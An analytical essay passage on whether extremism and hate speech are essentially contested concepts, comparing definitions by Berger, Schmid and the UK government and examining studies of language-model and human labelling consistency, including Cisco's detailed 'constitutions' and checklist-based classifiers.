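If using a concept means taking sides, it may be better to stop using it. Elizabeth Frazer suggested that Cassam could have presented his analysis as debunking the concept of extremism. She thinks extremism, fanaticism, authoritarianism and terrorism form a family, like Wittgenstein's games. People can draw a boundary around one of them for a special purpose, but whether they should is a political question. She fears that a philosopher who draws a sharp boundary will lend support to the surveillance or arrest of people who have broken no law.

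Cassam replies that having blurred boundaries does not debunk a concept. Wittgenstein was attacking mistaken accounts of concepts like "game", not the concepts themselves. Cassam takes his example of a debunked concept from the philosopher Philip Kitcher: the concept of a mermaid is useless for describing or explaining the world because there are no mermaids. Cassam says extremism is different because some people do push ideas to their limits, use extreme methods and share a mindset, and we need words for these things.

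He also thinks clear boundaries can protect people from the state. The British counterterrorism strategy moves from stopping terrorism, which is a tactic, to tackling extremism "in all its forms", on the grounds that no precise line separates terrorist and extremist ideologies. The best answer is to insist on drawing that line.

Cassam's reply on mermaids succeeds, but it supports his three narrower concepts better than the general one. If "ideological extremism", "methods extremism" and "psychological extremism" provide all the explanation, a social scientist could rename them and drop the word "extremism" without losing any explanatory power. Only the suggestion that the three belong together and deserve condemnation would be lost. Frazer's worry seems to be about that suggestion, and Cassam's examples don't answer it.

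### Gallie's conditions

People normally use "extremist" to condemn, so the concept is evaluative, as Gallie required of essentially contested concepts. The Practical Ethics blog post *Extremism And The Sensible Centre* collects examples of this use, including Benazir Bhutto's hope that people inspired by democracy would turn their backs on extremism. The concept is also complex, because it covers ideas, methods and mindsets, and people rank these differently. In 2025 a leaked British government review proposed basing policy on behaviours such as misogyny and spreading conspiracy theories, rather than on "ideologies of concern" such as Islamism. According to The Spectator's *What we get wrong about extremism* (2026), whose author regards the proposal as folly, ministers disowned it within hours.

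Extremism is also an open concept. RUSI's *Redefining Extremism* (2024) argues that working definitions should change with circumstances, and notes that in 2011 the main threat to Britain was Al-Qaida and the internet mattered much less. Circumstances have since changed in a way few people expected. In 2017, 73 per cent of referrals to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people becoming terrorists, were linked to a clear, dominant extremist ideology. In the year to September 2025, only 30 per cent were, according to the National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*. Some of the newer cases involve people who are fascinated by mass killing but have no clear ideology. Whether to call them extremists is the sort of question Gallie thought nobody could settle in advance.

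As with hate speech, only some of the people who disagree about what counts as extremism recognize their rivals' criteria. Cassam and his critics clearly understand one another, but many of the Leavers and Remainers who called each other extremists were probably just trading insults. Extremism also resembles hate speech in having agreed cases, such as Isis, but no exemplar in Gallie's sense. Both concepts are therefore essentially contested, provided that agreed cases and a common problem are enough to ensure that rivals are talking about the same thing.

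Extremism also differs from hate speech in that some people accept the label "extremist" with pride, while almost nobody accepts "hate speaker" that way. A year after King's letter, the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater told his party that extremism in the defence of liberty was no vice. More recently, the journalist George Monbiot wrote that if defending life on Earth made climate protesters extremists, they had to "own the label". Such speakers may be adopting the relative reading to reject the condemnation.

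A post can be hate speech in itself, but extremism belongs mainly to people, groups and ideologies, so a post is often only evidence of it. "Send them all back" might come from a committed neo-Nazi or from someone who has just lost a job, and it might take months of their posts to tell which.

Finally, governments have a larger stake in how extremism is defined than in how hate speech is defined. Official definitions of extremism usually protect the existing political order, so the state is defining a term that applies to some of its own opponents. Its definitions of hate speech mostly protect one group of citizens from another.

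### Berger's and Schmid's definitions

Berger defines extremism as the belief that the success or survival of one's own group is inseparable from the need for hostile action against an out-group. The action can range from verbal attacks to genocide, but the need for it must be unconditional. A genocidal war is therefore extremist, but an ordinary war is not, because the need to fight it depends on the situation. Political parties and football teams are not extremist just because they want to beat their rivals, since they can win without persecuting or sabotaging them. Both states and rebels can be extremist.

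This definition handles the earlier cases fairly well. King and the suffrage campaigners wanted equal rights, which they could obtain without lasting hostility to white people or to men. Even the arsonists saw setting fires as a means they would give up once women had the vote. The ANC's armed struggle was conditional in the same way. Berger can reach these verdicts without saying whether the causes were just.

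Berger's definition of extremism still requires evaluation, because people have to decide what counts as hostile. He says it is not extremist to disapprove of a religion, but it is extremist to demand the arrest or deportation of all its adherents. "Send them all back" would then be extremist if "them" means Muslims. Annotator B, who regards expulsion as a policy any citizen may advocate, would say that Berger has built a disputed political judgement into the word "hostile". The example also fits the rest of the definition poorly, because a demand for deportation does not show that the speaker thinks hostility will always be necessary. Berger acknowledges that intent is sometimes unclear.

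The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid combines the relative and substantive readings. He first describes extremism as political expression in democratic societies, usually on the far left or far right, that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable. He then says that extremist groups tend to be antidemocratic, fanatical, intolerant, uncompromising and willing to use any means. He adds that extremists prefer violence to persuasion and uniformity to diversity.

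Schmid's list is more concrete than Berger's formula, but "tend to" leaves open how many traits a group needs. The reference to the mainstream is a problem when the mainstream is itself intolerant. Segregationists in the 1950s were antipluralistic and often violent, yet much of white society in the South accepted them. Someone applying Schmid's account would have to choose between the listed traits and the reference to the mainstream, or take the whole country's mainstream as the standard. The account may not apply to the suffrage campaign at all, since a country in which no woman could vote was at best partly democratic.

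### The British definition

The British government has revised its definition of extremism more than once. Its 2011 version, which ministers developed slightly in 2015, described extremism as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values". Withers' *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) quotes the later wording, which lists democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect and tolerance between faiths among those values, and also counts calls for the death of British soldiers as extremist. In 2021, Khan and the police chief Mark Rowley took a different approach and defined hateful extremism as activity directed at an out-group that people see as a threat to their in-group. The activity had to serve a supremacist ideology and aim either to encourage a climate of violence or to erode democratic rights.

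The UK government's current text, *New definition of extremism (2024)*, was published on 14 March 2024. It draws on Khan and Rowley's report but drops the terms "in-group" and "out-group". It defines extremism as promoting or advancing an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms, to undermine or replace the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy, or intentionally to create "a permissive environment" in which others can do either. The definition guides departments in deciding whom to fund, meet or give a platform, and does not make anything a crime.

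Several further paragraphs, which the government calls an essential part of the definition, narrow it considerably. Lawful protest and campaigning to change the law are not extremism. "Intolerance" means an actively repressive approach, not strong dislike. Officials should first look for the intention behind a behaviour and, if that is unclear, for a pattern, typically three or more instances within six months. These paragraphs would protect a group like Extinction Rebellion, since they exempt protesters who sometimes cause disruption without threatening democracy or basic rights.

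The government said the new wording was narrower and more precise, but critics disagreed about whether it was. Lowe, in *New UK Definition of Extremism*, argues that some of the definition's terms cover groups and ideologies that people would not normally associate with extremism. Humanists UK, in *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024), welcomed some aspects but found other parts "broad, vague, and potentially arbitrary", and said the government had not done enough to build a consensus. The New Humanist article *The dangers of defining “extremism”* (2024) approves of dropping "British values", but reports the lawyer Adam Wagner's concern that "permissive environment" is too vague and could discourage free speech.

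Officials could answer Wagner's objection with further rulings, such as the one about three instances in six months. Such rulings would not answer Miriam Cates, then a Conservative MP, because she objected to the government's use of the category, however clearly it drew the boundary. New Humanist quotes her view that robust legal definitions of such terms are impossible in a democracy, and that the state should intervene only when people with extreme beliefs turn to violence or intimidation.

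The government also said that its definition reflects the "ordinary, commonsense meaning" of extremism and allows more precise use. These claims are hard to combine. The first lets critics object that the definition misrepresents extremism, an objection that would not apply if the definition were only a stipulation for deciding on grants and meetings.

The wording of the 2024 definition has not changed under the new government. *Protecting What Matters*, a UK government plan from March 2026, repeats it, says that the previous government failed to embed it properly, and promises new training and guidance so that departments and the police apply it consistently. In *Radicalism*, a minister's written answer to parliament, Jarvis (2026) says that this work is under way and that the accompanying rules on engagement are under review. The definition still has no statutory force. The Home Affairs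 Committee heard views on whether the definition was adequate, but its report, *Combatting new forms of extremism* (2026), treats that debate as beyond its scope. Khan told the committee that the definition was "quite good" but that nobody had yet put it into operation as she would have liked.

The two main parties have agreed on a text, but people still dispute how to use it. Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* relies on one journalist's account of a leaked official paper that draws on the 2024 definition. The paper reportedly lists concern about immigration and changing values among the features of "Christian extremism". A legal campaigner responded that wanting to preserve Britain's Christian heritage is not extreme. The paper apparently agrees that Christian nationalism is not intrinsically extremist, but says that violence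 and the overthrow of democracy may make it so. Part of this quarrel may be a misunderstanding, but people who accept the definition can still differ over whether a particular preacher's ideology is "based on" intolerance.

### Three definitions and 200,000 documents

Researchers who build extremism detectors have long faced the same disagreement. A 2023 review found that detection studies rarely shared a definition and concentrated on a few ideologies. Annotators of a multilingual dataset released in 2024 agreed little on how radical a post was. Neither finding shows what would happen if people applied different definitions to the same texts.

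In August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis ran that comparison in *Beyond the pale*. To find out how much extremist text language models encounter in training, they took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open English training corpus of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave each document to four language models with a definition adapted from Berger, Schmid or the British government, and asked for a yes or no. In a further run, each model was given all three definitions and asked whether the document met any of them. They then used a fifth model, GPT-4o mini, to recheck every flagged document with this combined question.

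The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, with the number that GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

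The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of definition. Under the British wording, Llama flagged three times as many documents as Gemma. Berger's definition produced the most flags with three of the models but the fewest with Qwen 2.5.

The combined question was partly a test of consistency, since any document that meets one definition must also meet "any of the three". Llama failed badly, flagging more documents under Berger alone than under the combined question. The other models were also inconsistent. Gemma flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition but accepted only 232 of those when it saw all three definitions. Averaged over the three definitions, it rejected 11 per cent of the documents it had flagged under a single definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis recommend Qwen 3.5 as the best balance of precision and consistency, and report a rate of 3 per cent for it,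 but their counts give about 10 per cent for Qwen 3.5 and 3 per cent for the older Qwen 2.5.

Gemma flagged 205 documents under Schmid's definition and 195 under the British one, with 154 flagged under both. Berger's definition shared 155 documents with Schmid's and 153 with the British one, but it also caught many that the others missed. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the Schmid and British definitions are "almost equivalent" in practical quantitative terms. This fairly describes the flagged documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, which numbered 157 under Schmid's definition and 150 under the British one, with 135 in both. Before that check, however, 92 of the 246 documents that Gemma flagged under either definition fell under only one of them. The check probably made the two sets more alike, because it used the same combined question for every document, whichever definition had caught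 it.

The equivalence may also be specific to this corpus. A pamphlet that peacefully argues for replacing parliament with village assemblies might well count as extremist under Schmid's definition, because it is anti-constitutional and far from the mainstream. It would not count under the British definition unless its ideology rested on violence, hatred or intolerance. The two definitions will agree closely on any collection that contains few such pamphlets.

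The models also did not apply the British definition as the government wrote it. Nikolaev and Mattheis date the text to 2014, a decade too early. More importantly, their prompt contained only the definition's opening sentence, with the reference to the UK's parliamentary system generalised to "liberal democracy", and omitted the paragraphs that the government calls essential. They also told the models to use only the document and to ignore its source and author, whereas the government tells officials to consider intention, patterns of behaviour and wider context. The researchers had little choice about leaving out this context, since a training corpus lacks most of it.

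Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read ten confirmed Gemma documents for each definition. She judged that two of the Berger documents, three of the Schmid documents and five of the British ones were extremist. Four of the Berger documents were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and one tried to make extreme ideas seem normal. Three of the Schmid documents were political discussions from outside Europe and America that she could not classify without more context. The other documents included news reports about terrorism and violent or highly partisan texts that she did not consider extremist.

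These figures do not establish that the British definition works best. Randomly splitting the twenty Berger and British documents into two groups of ten would produce a gap as large as five to two about a third of the time. The difference between Schmid's three and the British five is even less informative, because the two sets of ten came from largely the same pool. Only one person read the texts, three times on different days. Rereading reduces careless errors but can't establish whether another expert would agree.

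Mattheis also used her own criteria, counting a text as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. This fourth standard depends on earlier decisions about which narratives and figures are extremist. It also differs from Berger's definition, which counts verbal attacks among hostile acts. Some of the four documents she classed as hate speech may therefore have met the definition the model was applying, so her verdicts do not straightforwardly measure the model's accuracy.

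The headline estimate depends on the same choices. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about half of the confirmed documents contained extremist narratives or hate speech, which gives roughly 100 in the sample, or one in 2,000. Across the some 5 billion documents in Dolma, that would be about 2.5 million, but they claim only hundreds of thousands to allow for error. If hate speech is excluded, the share of the thirty documents that counted falls from just over half to a third. The sample contained no jihadist narratives, which may be because platforms had already removed them, partly by relying on lists of banned organisations.

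## What better definitions settle and what they leave open

Nikolaev and Mattheis's models often labelled different documents as extremist, but the definitions in their prompts were short. A longer definition can specify how to label the cases people find difficult and give examples. Paul Röttger and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if they tell annotators to apply one stated view, and descriptive if they ask annotators for their own. Descriptive guidelines suit research into what people find hateful. A classifier usually needs prescriptive ones, because inconsistent labels are hard to learn from. In *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed 20 hate speech datasets and concluded that many of the datasets' definitions are loose enough for annotators to apply their own views.

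### Three hundred lines on harassment

The best evidence for longer definitions comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, May 2026), a study by two Cisco researchers. They replaced paragraph-length definitions with "constitutions", long documents of rulings, one for each category of harmful content. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long and requires three elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. A labeller checks these in order and flags a conversation only if it has all three. The rest of the document specifies what each element includes and excludes, distinguishes harassment from neighbouring categories, and gives worked examples.

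Each conversation gets two labels per category, one for intent and one for content. If a user asks a chatbot for an abusive message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation counts as harassment for intent but not for content.

Berlin and Swanda find gaps in a constitution by having models from different companies label the same conversations. When two models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. For example, a paragraph on harassment may leave open whether abuse of a chatbot counts. Once the constitution excludes such abuse, models are unlikely to disagree about it.

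To test the method, they took 1,200 conversations per category from a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once under a paragraph and once under the constitution. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations three of them disagreed with a fourth, Claude Opus 4.6.

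| Model and label | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, hate speech, intent | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, hate speech, content | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The paper's headline claim that constitutions reduce disagreement up to 57-fold comes from the first row. For hate speech, the largest reduction was about sevenfold, and Gemini's improvement in the last row could easily be due to chance.

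Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people, using 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing AI systems. Three people and three models read the same constitutions. The people were not unanimous about hateful intent in about nine conversations (23.0 per 1,000), and the models in about five (13.5 per 1,000). The gap was even smaller for harassment, at 43.4 per 1,000 for people and 37.9 for models. It was large only for nonviolent crime, at 301.0 for people and 84.2 for models.

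A single ruling could account for most of that last gap. The constitution counts piracy as a nonviolent crime, but three of four annotators cleared a question about downloading a film for free, and about 100 requests like it. Berlin and Swanda think these annotators fell back on the intuition that piracy isn't really a crime. They argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind, whereas a model is given the full text with every conversation. Annotators also tended to file a conversation under one category when it belonged in several. Better training might correct that, but the documents change often, and annotators would need more training each time.

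These results suggest that much of the disagreement under short definitions comes from questions the definitions leave unanswered, and that answering them reduces it. They don't show that the answers match what people think. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 26 HarmBench conversations that people had called harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26. Later amendments improved the match, but the revised constitution still missed 48 per cent of the conversations that people called harassment.

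### Is hate speech the easy category?

Berlin and Swanda say that hate speech has "tight boundaries" that most definitions capture in a sentence. If so, it would be a poor example of a contested concept. Their evidence comes from HarmBench, where GPT-5.4 applied six definitions of each category: four published ones, Cisco's own paragraph and the constitution. For hate speech, switching between any two definitions, or between any definition and the human labels, changed the label in only 3 to 20 of every 1,000 conversations. For nonviolent crime, switching between definitions changed the label in 209 to 587 of every 1,000.

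However, HarmBench has no hate speech category, so it contains few conversations on which two definitions of hate speech could differ. They can differ only on a conversation that at least one of them flags. If ten of the 392 conversations were plausible candidates for hate speech and two definitions differed on eight of those ten, the disagreement rate would still be only about 20 per 1,000. A low rate may therefore reflect tight boundaries or a shortage of candidates.

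The ChatGPT conversations provide little evidence that hate speech is easy to classify. Under the paragraph definitions, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about hateful content at a rate of 12.1 per 1,000, compared with 8.1 per 1,000 for content promoting nonviolent crime, though the difference is within the margin of error.

The published definitions also differ in ways these tests would rarely show. Cisco's paragraph mentions "calls to exclusion", so it probably covers "Send them all back" if "them" means Syrians. The definition for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, covers only responses that demean or dehumanise people because of a personal characteristic, and annotator B would say the comment does neither.

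Even under the constitutions, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that in most cases each model had relied on a different provision of the same document. One model might apply a rule about slurs while another applied the exception for educational discussion. Each constitution also states how cautious labellers should be. For harassment, they should flag a conversation only if every required element is "unambiguously present", but the models differed over what was unambiguous. A person could decide these cases only by using their own view of how suspicious to be of the user.

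HarmBench includes a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. One of four annotators flagged the request as hate speech. The constitution covered the glorification of hate but not genocide denial, and Berlin and Swanda class this omission as a gap. Adding a line to the constitution would close the gap, but someone has to decide whether that line includes or excludes denial.

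### Short definitions and statutes

Earlier experiments had found much less benefit from definitions. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), 56 people judged 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Those with the definition wanted to ban 33 per cent of the tweets on average, compared with 18 per cent for the others, so the definition seems to have influenced their opinions.

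Twitter's definition did not consistently increase agreement. Ross and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and found values between 0.18 and 0.29. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. The definition was only two sentences long and did not explain what it meant by attacking people. The study is therefore good evidence that a short definition may achieve little, but only weak evidence that a longer one would fail too.

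Trained annotators can disagree about whether a statute covers a tweet, even though lawyers draft statutes carefully and courts interpret them. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in law or criminology whether 100 tweets were open to prosecution under Greek, Italian and British law. Crowdworkers had already labelled all the tweets hateful. The annotators spent about ten hours each, partly on further legal reading. Their average kappa was 0.19 for the Greek law, 0.42 for the Italian and 0.43 for the British. All three gave the same answer on 52 tweets under Greek law and on 67 under each of the others.

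One of the tweets that divided the annotators, "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", closely resembles the comment that divided A and B. Two annotators thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered the tweet prosecutable, given the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US-Mexico border. An instruction about whether to consider such background would have removed part of this disagreement, but the annotators would still have had to judge whether a tweet could incite violence, their main criterion and the one they found hardest to apply.

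The three annotators were a doctoral student, a master's student and someone with a master's degree, so experienced prosecutors might agree with each other more often. Prosecutors would also have precedents to follow, which work much like the rulings in Cisco's constitutions.

### Splitting the category into parts

Another approach is to ask annotators several narrow questions about each post. Korre and colleagues describe an earlier German study, by Zufall and colleagues, which turned the European Union's legal standard into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.52 and 0.70 on which group a post targeted and what kind of conduct it contained, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable. The final verdict could be less reliable simply because it depends on several answers, and annotators can disagree on each of them. The lower agreement therefore does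 not necessarily show that the verdict needs a judgement that the narrower questions leave out.

Khurana and colleagues propose building definitions from five parts:

- which groups can be targets
- whether socially dominant groups count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group the text must contain
- what consequences the speech must be liable to have.

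A research team or platform chooses a setting for each part. For the second part, it can leave out dominant groups, treat them like any other group, or include them only for the gravest speech, such as calls for violence. The insult "white devil", which is hate speech under some of the main definitions but not others, would count under only some of these settings. The scheme makes such choices visible, and many dataset builders had not made them. None of the 20 datasets took account of who was speaking, and only four explicitly limited hate speech to attacks on non-dominant groups.

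Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that annotators must still make some judgements. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, so annotators need to know how severe the violence must be to count. "#BanIslam" could be an attack on a religion, which Dutch law largely permits, or on its followers, which it does not. They argue that the purpose of the labels should determine the definition, so a platform that wants a welcoming site may define hate speech more broadly than a prosecutor would. That helps when people want the labels for different purposes, but it helps less when A and B both want a welcoming site and disagree about whether calls for deportation belong on it.

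*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never asks its annotator, a language model, for the label "hate speech". The model instead answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, each in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence another. A second program then converts the answers into a verdict.

### One comment, ten questions

Suppose "Send them all back" appears under a video about refugees, the writer is serious, and "them" clearly means Syrians. A and B might answer the checklist's ten questions as follows.

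| Question, shortened | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the text target people for a protected characteristic? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is it insulting, or does it convey hatred, contempt or inferiority? | Yes | No |
| 3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes? | No | No |
| 4. Does it dehumanise or demonise the group? | No | No |
| 5. Does it blame the group for society's problems? | No | No |
| 6. Does it advocate excluding the group or denying it equal rights? | Yes | Yes |
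| 7. Does it threaten the group or wish it harm? | No | No |
| 8. Does it call on others to commit violence? | No | No |
| 9. Is the speaker serious and endorsing the hateful message? | Yes | No |
| 10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked, threatened or demeaned for who they are? | Yes | No |

A and B agree on seven of the ten answers. This is progress, because neither can accuse the other of missing a threat or imagining a slur. Their original disagreement returns in the other three questions. On question 2, A thinks a demand to expel a whole nationality treats its members as inferior, while B sees a harsh policy without contempt. Question 9 is meant to exclude quotation and jokes, but its wording, "the hateful message", presupposes that the message is hateful. B agrees that the writer is serious but denies that the message is hateful.

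The answer to Question 10 depends on what "reasonably" means. A survey could show how many Syrians felt attacked by the comment, but someone would still have to decide what proportion was enough. B could also argue that those people had mistaken a policy for an insult.

Even complete agreement on the ten answers would not settle the label, because someone must decide which combinations of answers amount to hate speech. A thinks a "yes" to question 6 is enough, and Girón and colleagues take the same view when they explain why they included the question. But they decided against a fixed rule because it would impose one definition on datasets that follow different ones. They instead trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, to reproduce the hate speech labels already in a dataset. The rule for combining the answers therefore comes from the people who labelled the dataset,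 even though the model that answers the questions is not given "hate speech" as a possible answer. If those people mostly thought like B, the tree will tend not to flag posts that only advocate exclusion.

The checklist does often improve classification. Girón and colleagues compared it with asking the same model directly whether a post was hate speech. They measured the chance that each method would rank a random hateful post above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. Six of the eight models did better with the checklist on all five datasets. On one dataset, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 0.625 to 0.802. But part of the gain may come from the decision tree, because it had learned from labelled posts and the direct method had not.

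Girón and colleagues also value the checklist for exposing bad labels. In one example, a tweet combines a colloquial form of a racial slur with the word "dirty". The dataset labels it not hateful, but the checklist labels it hateful, and they call the dataset's label a clear mistake. They may be right, but annotators who read the slur as in-group slang could have chosen that label deliberately. Calling it a mistake assumes a view about whether such uses are hateful.

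### Whether models follow the definition they receive

A definition can improve a classifier's labels only if the model applies it. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested whether models do this by giving them false definitions. One of their datasets sorts posts into "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They first paired each label with its own definition, then rearranged the definitions in all five other possible ways, so that "normal" might have the definition of hate speech.

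They compared the models' answers with the original labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the right definitions and an average of 0.27 with the swapped ones. A model that followed the swapped definitions would have mislabeled most posts and scored around zero or slightly below, so GPT-4 seems to have largely kept to the usual meanings of the labels. LLaMA-3 fell only from 0.21 to 0.17. Phi-3 fell from 0.20 to 0.06, which could mean that it followed the swapped definitions more closely or that they made its answers more erratic.

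Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt, but these scores do not support that conclusion for hate speech. The models they tested are also old now. And the team deliberately left out definitions on which experts reasonably disagree, to keep a clear contrast between right and wrong. A model might fail to follow an absurd definition of "normal" but follow a defensible definition of hate speech that differs from the one it usually applies.

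*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, from September 2026, comes closer to that situation because all its criteria are sensible. A text is unsafe under the appearance criterion if its wording is conspicuously offensive, under the intention criterion if its author takes a harmful stance, and under the demonstration criterion if it contains a method or details that someone could copy. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion because it describes no method, yet Llama 3.1 labelled it unsafe under both.

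The researchers took two criteria at a time and separated the texts that should get the same label under both from those that should get different labels. Pair accuracy is the share of texts in a group for which the model gets both labels right. On different-label texts, a model that always gave a text the same label under both criteria would score 0, and one that chose each label at random would score about 0.25. The table gives pair accuracy for intention and demonstration, with same-label texts before the slash and different-label texts after it.

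| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.24 / 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.99 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 / 0.28 | 0.94 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.29 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.15 |

The high figures for Civil Comments are less impressive than they look, because most of those comments are probably safe under both criteria and a model can do well by clearing nearly all of them. The figures after the slash are the better test, and they are poor. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, every model did worse than chance.

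Models were better at distinguishing appearance from the other two criteria. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on the OpenAI texts that needed different labels for appearance and demonstration. But all four models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted rude words under the appearance criterion, although its wording excluded them.

Errors in the reference labels explain some of the low scores. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, and fixed thresholds turned the ratings into labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the labels matched the majority judgment of five people 82 per cent of the time for appearance, 84 for intention and 98 for demonstration. The sample was chosen to include many texts that needed different labels for intention and demonstration, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

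These results are compatible with Cisco's, because the criteria were much shorter than a constitution and most of Cisco's models were newer. Cisco also found that the small model GPT-5.4 Nano tended to react to harmful words without applying the exceptions. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not.

Cisco, however, measured how much models agree under one constitution. They may agree because they follow it, or because it happens to match tendencies they already share. A more direct test would give the same models two constitutions that differ in a single disputed ruling. If the models follow the text, their labels should change only on the posts that ruling covers.

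### The argument from stipulation

Suppose a platform adds the line "A demand to expel a national or ethnic group is hate speech" to its constitution. Capable annotators can then agree almost perfectly about "Send them all back", once they know that "them" means Syrians. If the platform instead adds "A demand to expel a national or ethnic group is not hate speech unless it includes an insult or a threat", agreement should be just as high. Each line is a stipulated definition, or part of one, and a reliability study would support both equally.

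This is the main reason to doubt that better definitions can end the dispute. The argument has four steps.

1. A stipulated definition can be precise enough for people to apply it in the same way, whatever they personally think hate speech is.
2. Their agreement then shows that they understand the definition, not that they accept it as a good account of hate speech.
3. People have reasonable but conflicting views about what makes speech hateful, and a definition that settles the cases dividing them has to favour some of those views.
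4. So agreement on how to apply a definition can coexist with an unresolved dispute about which definition to adopt.

The third step does not apply to merely vague categories, such as vehicles, because nobody defends rival accounts of them. But B can consistently apply the platform's first line correctly and still think the line misrepresents hate speech.

Better definitions may not secure agreement even on how to apply them, which further weakens the case for them. The legal annotators in Korre's study had statutes and still disagreed, and Cisco's models differed over what was "unambiguously present". When a definition uses evaluative words such as "reasonably", the people who apply it still have to settle part of the original dispute.

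A better objection is that definitions can change minds. People who live with a rule for long enough may come to see hate speech as the rule describes it, and the dispute would then fade. Ross's study offers some support, since participants who saw Twitter's definition were more willing to ban tweets. They also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. But they may have taken the second question to be about Twitter's rules. Even a lasting change of opinion would not show that the definition was right, because the opposite definition might have changed opinions too.

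If nobody can apply a definition consistently, a platform will treat similar posts differently, which is still a good reason to reject the definition. But a platform that cared only about reliability would choose crude definitions. A list of banned slurs is about as reliable as a definition can be, but it would allow "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur.

### Whether moving the dispute is progress

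Defenders of detailed definitions can accept all this and reply that the added line still improves how the dispute is handled. Without it, annotators settle the question of expulsion comment by comment, according to their own views, and nobody else can see how they did so. The added line lets the platform decide once, in a rule that users can read, critics can attack, and the platform can change without asking annotators to change their minds. People who post similar comments also get similar treatment.

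Before Berlin and Swanda wrote Cisco's harassment constitution, the company had a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a separate prompt for its classifier. These conflicted on, for example, whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The conflict had presumably affected labels, though nobody had chosen that result. To merge the three documents, the staff had to notice the question, debate it and record an answer.

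This reply is largely right and is compatible with the argument from stipulation. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* separates whether a model applies a criterion from whether anyone should apply it. Better definitions help answer the first question. They also make the criterion explicit, which gives people something definite to argue about when they turn to the second.

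But the reply assumes that people can see the decision, and long definitions do not guarantee this. Berlin and Swanda do not publish their constitutions, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail and contain examples that people could misuse. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to read or challenge the rulings. Cisco's customers get documentation based on the constitutions, but that documentation might not reveal a disputed ruling.

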